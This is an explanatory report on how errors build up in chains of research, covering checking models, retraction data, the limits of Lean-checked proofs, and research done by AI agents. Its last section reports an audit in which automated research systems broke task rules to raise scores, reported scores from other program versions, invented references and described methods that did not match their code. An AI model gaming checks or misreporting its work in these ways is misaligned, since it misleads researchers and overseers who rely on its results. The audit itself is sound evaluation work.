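An agent can fail a task without producing a false result that others might use. Its program may crash, or a researcher may see that the output makes no sense and discard it. The error rate ε counts only the wrong results that are not discarded and become available to others. Suppose that agents succeed on 46% of tasks, as OpenAI's agents did on two-to-four-hour tasks, and that researchers discard 90% of the failures. About 10% of the results they keep are then wrong. If they discard 99% of the failures, only about 1% are wrong (own calculation). Catching failures can therefore matter as much for chains of results as reducing the number of failures.

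Success rates can also include tasks that people helped with. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, which covers an earlier period than the October figures, reports that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks at OpenAI needed at least one human intervention. Someone who steps in halfway through a task is in effect checking the chain at that point. Without such help, agents would have a higher error rate than the assisted successes suggest.

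Within a task, an agent can repair an earlier step when a later one doesn't work. A published premise is much harder to repair because its author may have moved on and several other results may already depend on it. For example, OpenAI withdrew three mathematical manuscripts because a sign error undermined one argument and the work that depended on it. METR stresses that solving 1,000 separate one-hour problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not a 1,000-hour task. A long chain of papers is somewhere in between, since each paper is a separate piece of work but depends on the ones before it. The chain could be more or less reliable than a single task of the same total length.

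The tasks in these tests also have answers that someone can score, and agents have improved fastest on such tasks because developers can train them on automatically checked answers. Progress has been slower where no quick check exists, which is also where unverified chains are likely to be longest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes some tasks of this kind from METR's November update. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI systems, and the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful.

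## How much checking it takes to remove inherited errors

An old error disappears from a field only if checkers find the results that depend on it faster than researchers add new ones. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues study this race in a model called the *cumulative knowledge process*. (The thresholds below come from the latest revision of their paper, which corrects several errors that readers found in the proofs.) The process adds one result at a time:

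1. The new result gets one premise, drawn at random from the results still in circulation. A result's chance of being the premise is proportional to one plus the number of circulating results that already build directly on it, so popular results attract more new work.
2. The new step is wrong with probability ε, and nobody notices at first.
3. With probability p, someone checks the new result and the k results before it in its chain. (From here on, p is the chance of a check, not the chance that a false premise does harm.)
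4. If the checker meets a wrong step or an already condemned result, they condemn everything from that point up to the new result. Nobody builds on a condemned result again.

### A small tree

Suppose the dye in the drug example glows for the wrong protein. The blood test relies on the dye, the trial and a population survey both rely on the blood test, and the dose model relies on the trial. All five results are false, although only the dye's own step is wrong. The probability that the next result builds on a given result is proportional to one plus the number of results that already use it directly. That weight is 2 for the dye, 3 for the blood test, 2 for the trial, and 1 each for the survey and the dose model, so the next result builds on the blood test with probability 3/9 and on the survey with probability 1/9.

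Suppose the next result is a screening guideline based on the survey, and the team writing it checks three steps back. They examine the survey, the blood test and the dye, find the error, and reject all three along with their own guideline. The trial and the dose model stay in circulation because they are on another branch.

Someone then derives the dosing schedule from the dose model. A checker who goes back two steps examines the dose model and the trial, finds both sound, and does not remove the false schedule. If the checker had gone back one more step, they would have reached the discredited blood test and removed the whole branch.

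### When errors die out

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues first analyse a simple version in which the first result is wrong and every later step is right, so all the other falsehoods are inherited. They prove three results:

- If p is at least 6/7 and k is at least 5, checkers eventually condemn every false result.
- If p is at most 1/4, there is a positive probability that false results stay in circulation for ever, however deep the checks go.
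- If k is 2, the same is true for any p below 1.

A positive probability of survival can still be small. If p is 0.16, the first result built on the error exposes it 16% of the time, and the tree ends there. But the error's chance of surviving approaches one as it spreads into more branches. Nobody has proved what happens when p is between 1/4 and 6/7, or whether checks of three or four steps can ever be enough in this version.

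The proof that errors die out gives every false result in circulation a score, and the score doubles with each step away from the bottom of its tree. The score is also proportional to one plus the result's number of direct users. Let Φ be the total score and D the total of the user counts, each with its one added. An unchecked new result raises Φ by 3Φ/D on average. A check that reaches the bottom of the tree removes the lowest result and brings everything left at least one step closer to a condemned result, so it at least halves Φ. In a large tree, the chance that a new result lands close enough to the bottom for this, and that someone checks it, is at least p(2k − 3)/D. The average change in Φ is therefore less than

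(Φ/D) × (3 − p(2k − 3)/2)

which cannot be positive if p(2k − 3) is at least 6. With k = 5, that means a p of at least 6/7. Small trees need the same p even though every check reaches the bottom, so deeper checks do not lower the threshold in this proof. A total that falls on average, never goes below zero and always changes by at least one can only settle at zero, and then no false results are left.

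The survival proof uses a count of the false tree's branch tips plus the separate pieces into which checks have broken it. An unchecked new result adds a tip more than half the time, while a check removes at most one tip and one piece. The count therefore rises by more than 1/2 − 2p on average, which is positive up to p = 1/4. The depth of the checks makes no difference because even the deepest check follows a single path and leaves the side branches in place.

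Two-step checks fail for another reason. When a false result has an already condemned premise and one direct user, a two-step check can expose it only if the new result builds directly on it. As the tree of results that depend on it grows, the chance that the next result builds directly on it falls in inverse proportion to the tree's size. By the time one does, the tree has on average produced many other results in the same position, and some of their trees can keep growing the same way.

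### Rare but deep checks

Even if errors survive, deep checks can keep them from forming one large connected mass. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues prove that if

12/(2k − 3) ≤ p

then the largest connected piece of false results grows no faster than about t^0.55, where t is the number of results so far. Any single piece thus becomes a vanishing share of the total. With p = 0.1, k must be at least 62, which in most fields would mean tracing a result back to its foundations.

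This theorem has little practical force because its bound contains a constant of about 4 × 10^11 at k = 62, so it rules nothing out until the field has around 10^26 results (own calculation). Smaller fields may well behave better than the bound guarantees, but simulations would be needed to show this. The theorem also limits only the size of each piece, so the number of pieces can keep growing.

### Several premises, sabotage and unreliable checks

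Brandenberger and colleagues extend the model to results with several premises and to other ways of choosing premises, including picking each earlier result with equal probability. They also let an adversary insert some results, choosing each one's premises and whether its step is wrong. For any ε below 1, frequent and deep enough checks still remove all errors if the adversary acts rarely enough. But errors can always survive if a result's weight in the choice of premises grows as fast as the cube of the number of results that already use it.

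A check may also recognise a wrong step only some of the time. The proofs still hold if p is multiplied by the chance that it does. If checkers were as unreliable as the *BMJ* reviewers, checking every new result would be equivalent to a p of about 0.29, far below 6/7.

Errors can also survive whenever p is below ε, under any rule for choosing premises. The proof counts the starting points of false branches, which are wrong steps and sound steps whose premise is condemned. A new result adds a starting point if it is wrong and unchecked, with probability ε(1 − p), and removes at most one if it is right and checked, with probability (1 − ε)p. The expected count therefore grows by at least ε − p per result. If people decide separately for each premise whether to check it, p has to be multiplied by the average number of premises.

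The table combines the two papers' conditions for a field where each result relies on one premise and popular premises are more likely to be chosen (own calculation from the published formulas).

| Error rate per step | Errors die out, with k of at least 5, if p is above about | Errors can survive at any depth if p is below about |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one old error) | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.86 | 0.26 |
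| 50% | 0.91 | 0.50 |

The threshold for removing errors hardly depends on the error rate ε. Above it, few false results are in circulation at any time. At ε = 5% and p = 0.9, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' bound puts the expected number of false results at no more than about 0.5% of the number of true ones, which is roughly the rate at which new errors get past the first check.

More premises per result can help remove errors. With three premises per result and no new errors, Brandenberger and colleagues' condition gives a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.86, and checks of three steps are enough. Their checks also detect when the last result examined rests on a condemned one, which is equivalent to about one extra step. Extra premises made unchecked ancestry grow faster in the branching calculation, but here each premise can trigger its own check. A result with three premises therefore gets up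 to three checks, and an error found through any of them condemns the new result. The benefit thus requires extra checking, and the proof shows no benefit from extra premises when new errors keep arriving.

Brandenberger and colleagues also simulated the process with one, two and five premises per result. Each run began with a chain of 25 false results, only the first of which contained a wrong step, and then added 2,000 new results. They ran every combination of p and k twenty times. Errors seemed to switch from surviving to dying out at a fairly definite value of p, and extra premises made them die out more easily, even when a quarter of new steps were wrong. An error that survived all 2,000 additions might still have died out later.

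### What faster production does to p

If each check uses one unit of a field's checking capacity, p equals the verified share, μ/λ. With fixed capacity, a tenfold rise in output divides p by ten. The imagined field doubles its checking while its output rises tenfold, so its p falls from 0.8 to 0.16. Nobody has proved whether errors die out or can survive when p is 0.8, but they can survive at any depth when p is 0.16.

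This estimate is generous, because a check of five steps examines six results. If each result needs a full check, p is 0.13 before the agents arrive and 0.027 afterwards. To raise p to 6/7 at that depth, the field would have to examine about 51,000 results a year, but it can examine only 1,600.

Checkers in the model don't record which results they have verified, so they check popular premises repeatedly. If a field recorded its successful checks, each new check could stop at the first verified result. Even then, p = 6/7 would take at least about 8,600 checks a year, more than five times the field's capacity.

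Reducing the rate of new errors does not solve this problem. A low enough ε can make up for longer chains when the foundations are sound. But the simple version of the model has no new errors, and the old one can survive whenever p is at most 1/4. Agents that never make a mistake could carry a decades-old error forward indefinitely if they trust their premises and people check only 16% of the new results.

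The theorems also keep p constant. If production grows by 20% a year and checking by 5%, p falls from 6/7 to 1/4 in a little over nine years (own calculation), so a field can start in the safe range and leave it. Checkers in the model also never reject a true result, but a real checker that raises false alarms could remove a whole chain of sound work.

### What happens after someone finds an error

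In the model, when someone finds an error, the results on other branches that depend on it stay in circulation. Brandenberger and colleagues defend this as realistic because someone who finds a mistake may tell its author and the writers of the few other papers they checked, but has no time to contact everyone who relied on it, and no central agency does so. A complete map of dependencies would make it possible to notify them all.

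The assumption that nobody builds on a condemned result is too optimistic, because retracted papers are still cited. Mohasel Arjomandi (2026), in *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?*, compared 11,788 retracted biomedical papers with others from the same journals and years. The retracted papers had about 1.3 times as many citations as the others in each of the five years before the retraction year, 0.66 times as many in the year after it, and 0.47 times as many a year later. Retraction therefore cut their relative citation rate by nearly two-thirds within two years, whereas in the model it would have dropped to zero.

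Many retracted papers are never cited again, and a few account for many of the later citations. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found that 53% of a random sample of retracted papers had at least one citation from a year or more after retraction. The median paper had one such citation, and a single paper had 637 of the 2,210. Continued citation is worse in the microRNA literature, where about 30% of the retracted articles with citations had more after retraction than before, according to *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*.

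Most authors who cite a retracted paper seem not to know it was retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, examined 13,252 passages that cited a biomedical paper after the year of its retraction, and only 5.4% acknowledged the retraction. Publicity makes acknowledgment more common. *Assessment of Citations of the Retracted Article by Wakefield et al* found that by 2018, 54 of the 61 works citing Andrew Wakefield's retracted paper on vaccines and autism noted the retraction. Some retractions are also hard to see. *An analysis of retracted papers in Computer Science* found that only 98 of 120 retracted papers were clearly labeled as retracted on at least one public version.

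Not all of these citations pass on errors, since journals also retract papers for plagiarism or duplicate publication. Medical reviews give firmer evidence because they use trials' numbers directly in their own results. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted trials and found 312 of them in 847 systematic reviews. In 38% of the reviews, at least one of the trials had been retracted before the review came out.

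They then recalculated 3,902 of the reviews' pooled results without the retracted trials, which changed the direction of the effect or its statistical significance in 21% of them. This is a rare estimate of how often a bad premise ruins a result that depends on it. It is probably low for research in general, because a pooled result usually has other trials to support it. The reviews with the most seriously distorted results were used in 157 clinical guidelines.

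Corrections seldom reach work that relies on a retracted paper. Gavi's *Retracted papers are used in clinical guidelines* describes a study of 127 reviews and guidelines that cited already retracted trials without caution, none of which were corrected within two years. Of another 239 whose trials were retracted later, fewer than one in twenty were. Errors can also spread to papers that don't cite the original source. In a case that Hsiao and Schneider cite, 23 papers relied on information from a retracted paper, which they had taken from other papers that cited it.

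AI agents could do better than people here, because looking up the status of every premise costs them little. OpenAlex, an open index of research, flagged 392 of the 397 retracted papers in Gracia's sample. But an agent that relies on what it learned in training may miss the retraction. Gracia estimates that one scientific training collection contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that nothing in the collection mentions the retraction for 79% of them. (An AI model did the readings behind these estimates.)

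Labels seem to make language models much more likely to choose corrected text over the original. Gracia also showed five models original and corrected passages of EU law side by side. Without labels, they chose the corrected passage 53% of the time, little better than chance. When both passages were dated and the corrected one was labeled as a correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time.

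### Whether use is itself a test

If every use of a result tested it, ten times as many results would bring ten times as many tests, and p would not fall as output grew. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues include part of this idea in their model by starting every check from a new result. They reason that people rarely check results that nobody uses.

The citation data give this argument some support. Retracted papers had more citations before retraction than comparable papers did, as one would expect if use exposes errors. But striking or fraudulent claims may attract both citations and scrutiny. The same data show that papers can be used more than average for five years before anyone retracts them. The retracted papers that Hsiao and Schneider studied had a median of one citation before the year of retraction, so heavy use cannot have exposed most of them.

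A one-step check covers only the result that a new result directly builds on. In the model, errors can survive such checks even if nearly everyone makes them. The two papers that built on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes construction did so without even a one-step check.

Practical use can test a whole chain at once. If patients on the dosing schedule get no better, a result it depends on may be wrong, and this can come to light even if nobody has read the earlier papers. But the failure does not show which result is wrong. The researchers may suspect their own step, drop the project and publish nothing, which leaves the false premise in circulation. In the model, every successful check leads to the whole path being publicly rejected. Practical use has a similar effect only when people report their failures and trace them back to the source.

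## What machine-checked proofs leave unchecked in mathematics

Checking has a better chance of keeping pace with AI agents in mathematics than in any other field, because a computer can check any proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The best system in the First Proof test still got one problem in ten wrong, but Lean would reject an invalid proof before anyone could build on it. Lean cannot check whether a formal theorem means what its readers think it means, so the work left unchecked is in the statements and definitions.

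### What Lean checks

A theorem in Lean has a *statement*, which is code that defines a claim, and a *proof*, which is code that derives it. The *kernel*, Lean's small trusted program, checks each proof against what it has already accepted. Lean can also list the axioms (assumptions taken without proof) that a theorem depends on, including those inherited from earlier theorems. If an agent left a gap in any of these proofs, it appears in the list. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem* (2026), language models wrote all the Lean code for a theorem behind a landmark result in quantum complexity theory. The list for the paper's main theorem contains only Lean's three standard axioms for classical mathematics.

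A Lean theorem can't inherit an error from its formal premises. Its unverified depth is zero whether the chain beneath it has three levels or 300. The agents' error rate hardly matters either, because a proof that fails the check wastes computing time but never becomes a premise.

However, a theorem's statement can still include an unproved premise as a condition. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, the forensic psychiatrist Hiroki Fukui (2026) describes his own sixty-page argument that no three-by-three magic square consists of nine different square numbers. One step needed certain expressions never to take square values, but the manuscript showed only that they were not squares of polynomials. (The expression t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial, yet it equals 1, a square number, when t is 0.) To translate the argument into Lean, Fukui had to state the missing claim as a condition.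 Lean then accepted the theorem that *if* the claim holds, no such square exists, and it listed no extra axioms. The condition is visible in the theorem's statement, but someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the proof might think the problem solved.

### Faults in the checker

A fault in the kernel could put every theorem in doubt, because a single contradiction in a logical system allows a proof of any statement. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, call this a "Single Point of Collapse". They report that in the summer of 2026, automated tools and AI agents got invalid proofs past Lean, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns sequences of whole numbers. Nanoda, a separately written checker, also missed the errors, so using a second checker did not help where both had the same weakness.

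Such a fault is still much easier to repair than a false premise in other fields, because anyone can fix the checker and run every stored proof again. Rechecking can be fast, as it was for the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of it in 17 million lines of Lean, written with Anthropic's model Claude. Dozens of people compiled the code within about a day, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Fukui notes that two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

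### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 open problems. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error in one of them invalidated an argument there and a construction that the other two relied on. This was an own error in the first manuscript and an inherited error in the other two.

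OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文*, 2026). The revisions repaired proofs, corrected statements, replaced an outdated citation, and clarified some assumptions and dependencies. These clarifications suggest that readers could not always tell what a manuscript depended on. There seems to be no public count of how many of the remaining 719 manuscripts depend on one another, so the depth of unverified dependencies in the release is unknown.

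The correction went unusually well because one company had produced all three manuscripts and could withdraw the manuscript where the error began along with the two that depended on it. That would have been harder if other researchers had already built on them. Three withdrawals in a day give only a minimum for the number of faulty manuscripts, since nobody could have read 722 papers carefully in that time.

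None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak evidence for formal checking, because the withdrawals trace back to a single error. About 55% of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so an error placed at random would have fallen in one of those more than half the time. The better reason to trust Lean's kernel is that it rejects any step that a sign error makes invalid.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

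About 45% of OpenAI's manuscripts came with some Lean code, but this does not mean that Lean had checked 45% of the results. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), sets out four questions to ask first:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not a different one?
4. Do Lean's kernel and other checkers accept the proof?

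For many of OpenAI's papers, nobody had yet asked all four questions, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures on the rest. Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 (13%) have code that does not even state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise. DeMillo and Lipton report that OpenAI itself counts 162 papers as machine-verified, about half the number with some Lean code.

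Whether later work rests on a checked proof depends on which version it uses. An agent that imports the corollary from the Lean code relies on a result the kernel has checked, but a mathematician who cites the paper for Lech's conjecture relies on an unchecked proof. The mathematician may not realize this because the paper comes with Lean code.

A formal statement that looks right can still be wrong. Buzzard gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It compiles but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of it but accept a disproof. A participant in the discussion *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (2026) describes a similar case involving a conjecture from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS).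 The conjecture was about positive integers, but its formal version also allowed zero, and an AI model used zero to disprove the formal version.

Even if few formal statements contain errors like this, a large share of accepted proofs can be proofs of those statements. Suppose that 2% of the open problems in a collection have a formal version that is easy because of a mistake, and that agents solve 90% of those but only 3% of the correctly stated ones. Then 38% of the accepted proofs answer the wrong question (own calculation, with invented rates). If agents improved enough to solve half of the correctly stated problems, the share would fall to 3.5%. Formal checking is therefore least informative about problems that agents rarely solve, unless people have checked the statement beforehand.

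The website Left to Solve offers tens of thousands of open problems to anyone with an AI agent and uses a proof checker to decide whether a submission counts. One day in late November 2026, agents submitted 520 proofs and Lean accepted 357 of them. At that point the site listed a total of 368 accepted proofs, mostly of known results, and no solved open problems. Yet by 1 December, Tom's Guide had run the headline "AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend."

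A day later, DeMillo gave the headline number of solved problems as 2,616 on the blog Number 10 (*Left to Solve AI Math Claims Face Verification Concerns*, 2026). He wrote that thousands of the accepted proofs still needed someone to judge them, and that "many" had already turned out to address the wrong question. Neither he nor the site's November counts give an exact number for these, so the failure rate is unknown. A proof that addresses the wrong question does little harm in a database, but it creates verification debt when someone sees the problem marked as solved and uses the answer.

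### Definitions that few people have read

A statement can also be wrong because the definitions it uses are wrong. Buzzard's main example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. The file containing the statement is in Tau Ceti, a library of Lean code written by AI, and imports more than 250,000 lines from that library. Only about 5,600 of those lines affect what the theorem means, because they contain the definitions. They include the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit none of the infinite families. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked these definitions of the sporadic groups carefully.

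Buzzard considers the proof itself the strongest evidence that the definitions are right. If the library had left out one of the sporadic groups, the classification would be false and no valid proof could exist. But a proof rules out only mistakes that make the theorem false. If a definition admitted too many groups, the theorem would be weaker and easier to prove, and Lean would still accept the proof.

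In *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026), Kallel and El Louadi measured how much of a formal proof a person still has to read. They distinguish whether each step follows from the last, whether the formal statement matches the informal question, and whether the result matters. The kernel checks only the first. Their data come from an earlier OpenAI release of ten results in August 2026, not from the 722 manuscripts. The proofs took up 20.6 MB and the statements 55.6 KB, so people needed to read only about 0.26% of the code.

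The twelve statement files contained 218 definitions written specially for them, rather than the Mathlib versions, which many people have examined. A reader has to compare each new definition with its usual meaning. The project's own records listed the review status as "agent-reviewed".

The formula for chains of results also works for definitions. If each special definition has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, and the main result uses them all, the chance that the statement is right falls with their number (own calculation, with an invented error rate):

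| Result in the August release | Special definitions | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sofic group | 3 | 0.97 |
| Connes rigidity conjecture | 22 | 0.80 |
| Closest vector problem | 40 | 0.67 |
| Spherical codes | 60 | 0.55 |

A theorem's proof can have an unverified depth of zero while the theorem's meaning depends on dozens of unchecked definitions. If one of those definitions is wrong, later Lean theorems that build on the first will still be valid, but they will carry the same misunderstanding.

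Careful human projects have had similar problems. Kallel and El Louadi cite one in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. The density bound contained an error term with a constant that could differ between packings, but the intended theorem needed a single constant for all of them. Fukui reports that experts also found a weakness in an early formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The zeta function, which the hypothesis is about, is undefined at 1, but Lean assigns it a value there. If that value had been zero, the hypothesis as stated would have been trivially false. The value is about −0.98, and the current statement excludes this point.

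Experts had examined the statement long before Alpöge proved it. After the release, people only had to confirm that the code proved exactly Mathlib's version of it, and they did so with two independent programs.

Good organisation can make this work manageable for less famous theorems. *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (2026) puts the main theorems, and every definition they need that is not already in Mathlib, into one 170-line file, less than a hundredth of the project. For the quantum complexity theorem, the team and one of the original paper's authors audited the statement and every definition it depends on, down to Lean's basic terms. Agents had written all of the code, so AI authorship does not prevent people from thoroughly checking a statement's meaning.

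### When the code and the paper prove a theorem differently

The proof in the paper may also differ from the one in Lean, even if both end in the same theorem. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations with its Lean version and concludes that the two do not correspond. An AI that translates a proof succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it may replace a faulty argument with a sound one. The theorem is then true, but the written proof may still be wrong.

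This makes no difference to someone who needs only the theorem. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) have little doubt that OpenAI's solution is correct, though they find the written proof mostly incomprehensible. But researchers often borrow a lemma or a construction from the middle of a proof. Two papers took OpenAI's construction as stated, and the Lean check supports them only to the extent that the construction in the text matches the one in the code.

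Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve in general. This rules out a perfect translator for all possible texts, but leaves open how often a good translator would get ordinary papers right. A more practical approach is LeanTrail, a program described in *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026), which matches each definition, lemma and theorem in a paper to the Lean code so readers can see which parts have a formal counterpart.

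### Whether there are enough readers

Kallel and El Louadi argue that no program can fully take over the job of comparing a formal statement with an informal question. The program would need a formal version of the question, and someone would have to judge whether that version was faithful. The argument shows that a person has to settle the meaning at some point, but not that every new theorem needs a fresh human judgement or that AI can't find most mismatches. In the OEIS case, the AI-generated summary included a note that the counterexample used zero and did not settle the original conjecture.

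How much Lean helps depends on how long a person takes to check a statement. If a full check takes 20 hours, the imagined field has 32,000 hours of checking a year for 10,000 results. If Lean checks the proofs and people check only the statements, the verified share returns to 0.8 at four hours per statement, and every result can be checked at 3.2 hours (own calculation). At 20 hours per statement, the share stays at 0.16.

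Both outcomes are plausible. Kallel and El Louadi estimate that the right person could read the 223 lines of OpenAI's statement about the Connes rigidity conjecture in an afternoon. But certifying that the definitions match the conjecture requires one of the few specialists in operator algebras who also read Lean and are willing to spend days on it. The imagined field needs only a fivefold reduction in hours. Separating the statements from the proofs reduced the code to read by a factor of 379, but hours of expert judgement do not shrink in proportion to lines of code.

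The Connes result shows what can happen when no suitable reader comes forward. Within a day of its release, a critic wrote that the groups it constructed lacked a property the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rejected the criticism, other people found an apparent error in it, and some participants asked language models which side was right. The dispute was still open after four weeks. There was no such dispute over another OpenAI result, a counterexample to Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which the company had announced in May. Five mathematicians published a readable, human-checked version of that result on the same day.

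DeMillo and Lipton think the central problem is the shortage of attention. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem by reading, criticising, simplifying and using its proof. DeMillo and Lipton now object that releases like OpenAI's oblige the whole community to act as unpaid moderators. They suggest that a company with an important result should send someone to present it at a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and answer questions. The work of explaining results would then fall to the company, which can choose how many it releases.

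Their prediction about formal proofs is less convincing. They expect that for truly interesting theorems, disagreements over definitions will never end and formal provers will always report failure. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample. People still had to agree on the statement, but they did so before the proof arrived, and their agreement could then support a proof that nobody had read in full.

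In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, the mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) worries less about errors than about what people learn from a proof. Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the later work that a quick solution creates. Cohn thinks current models are much better at solving problems than at explaining the solutions, which leaves other people to do the slow, unpleasant work of understanding them, for which mathematicians get little credit. Someone who reads a proof line by line also tends to notice when its statement makes no sense, and Kallel and El Louadi point out that mathematics loses this incidental check when only the kernel checks the proof. If later authors import results without understanding them, they will notice fewer of the remaining mistakes as they use the theorems.

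Avigad and colleagues are more optimistic, but they do not want to formalise everything as fast as possible. They describe how one company's AI-generated formal proof about sphere packing was so hard to clean up that the mathematicians already working on it threw the code away and wrote their own, still with AI's help. They also report that many of the formal versions in OpenAI's October release differ from the written ones in subtle or significant ways. But they praise some AI results that other mathematicians have since built on, and they look forward to agents that write formal proofs as they work and drop any line of reasoning that fails to compile.

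They want a much larger library of good quality for that, which would also reduce the number of definitions left unchecked. Experts need to check a shared definition only once, however many theorems use it. A mistake in it would affect all of those theorems, but the definition would also have far more readers than any of the 218 special definitions in OpenAI's August release.

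## AI and alignment research carried out by AI agents

Most AI research has no checker like Lean's kernel, because its results are mainly measurements of how trained models behave, which nobody can derive from axioms. Generation times are short, because many experiments need only code and computing power, and an agent can start the next one as soon as the last one ends. Unverified depth is about L/τ when checks arrive in order, so slow checks and short generation times both increase it.

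### How much of the research agents lead

Anthropic estimates in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimates rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work that Claude led.

The 26% figure does not measure how much of Claude's work has been verified, since a person may check that work carefully or hardly at all. Anthropic also measures how well it can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its systems, and how it allocates computing power. The oversight measure comes closest to measuring verification, but it concerns agents' actions, and an agent can stay within its permissions and still report a false result.

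The 26% also does not show how much production has grown. Before Anthropic published it, a reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that such measures do not account for how AI changes the work a company does. If agents run hundreds of small experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, their share rises even if people do as much as before. In its August risk report, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The tenfold jump in the imagined field therefore remains hypothetical, even at a company where agents lead about a quarter of the work.

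Outsiders have trouble checking these claims. Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but then redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

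### What an audit of agent-written papers found

*ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) audited 75 papers by five automated research systems, including one the team had built. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, such as moving data cheaply between cloud providers. All five systems used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

For each paper, the researchers reran the code to see whether it gave the reported score, looked for code that broke the task's rules to raise that score, looked up every reference, and compared the method described in the paper with the code. AI models did much of the judging. People then reviewed every problem flagged by the first three checks and a sample of the comparisons between method and code.

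| System | Scores that reproduced | Papers whose code broke the rules | Invented references | Papers whose method matched the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
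| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

In the four systems that Meng and colleagues did not build, 18 of 48 scores failed to reproduce (own calculation). Some of these failures were technical, such as a missing helper file. Others were plain misreporting. In four papers, AI Scientist-v2 reported a score from a different version of the program than the one it submitted. One of them claimed 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. (This system was designed for other kinds of task, which explains most of its rule-breaking and some of its mismatches between method and code.)

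AutoResearchClaw's writing agent never saw how the final program worked, so it made up names and descriptions for the algorithms. A reader would struggle to notice this, because each stage of the system accepts the previous stage's output without checking it. Meng and colleagues point out that the finished paper can look coherent because all its sections repeat the same error.

AutoResearchClaw's three invented references all came from one error. The software comes with a list of important papers that gives one of them the wrong title, and it copied that entry into all three papers on one problem. A model that assumes independent errors would count these as three separate errors.

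ScientistOne avoids most of these failures by linking each claim to a log entry, a reference or a piece of code, and checking the links before it finishes the paper. It still described one program as using a language model to guide its search when the code contained no language model. The comparison probably favours ScientistOne, since the same team designed the system and the audit. The team also wrote that all five systems matched or beat human experts on every task, but in its table of scores three of them did worse than the experts on the cloud problem.

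Research can link its claims to evidence and still be unsound. An automated reviewer accepted only six of ScientistOne's 15 papers and gave them an average of 2.3 out of 4 for soundness. The standard requires a cited work to exist and the paper to describe it accurately, but the cited finding can still be false. The method therefore removes many of the errors a paper introduces, but not those it inherits from the work it cites.

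Agents are now good at one part of verification, which is reproducing a published paper's results from its code and data. On CORE-Bench, which tests this, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Rerunning the code would expose AI Scientist-v2's misreported scores, but it would not reveal a faulty measurement, because the code would produce the same faulty output again.

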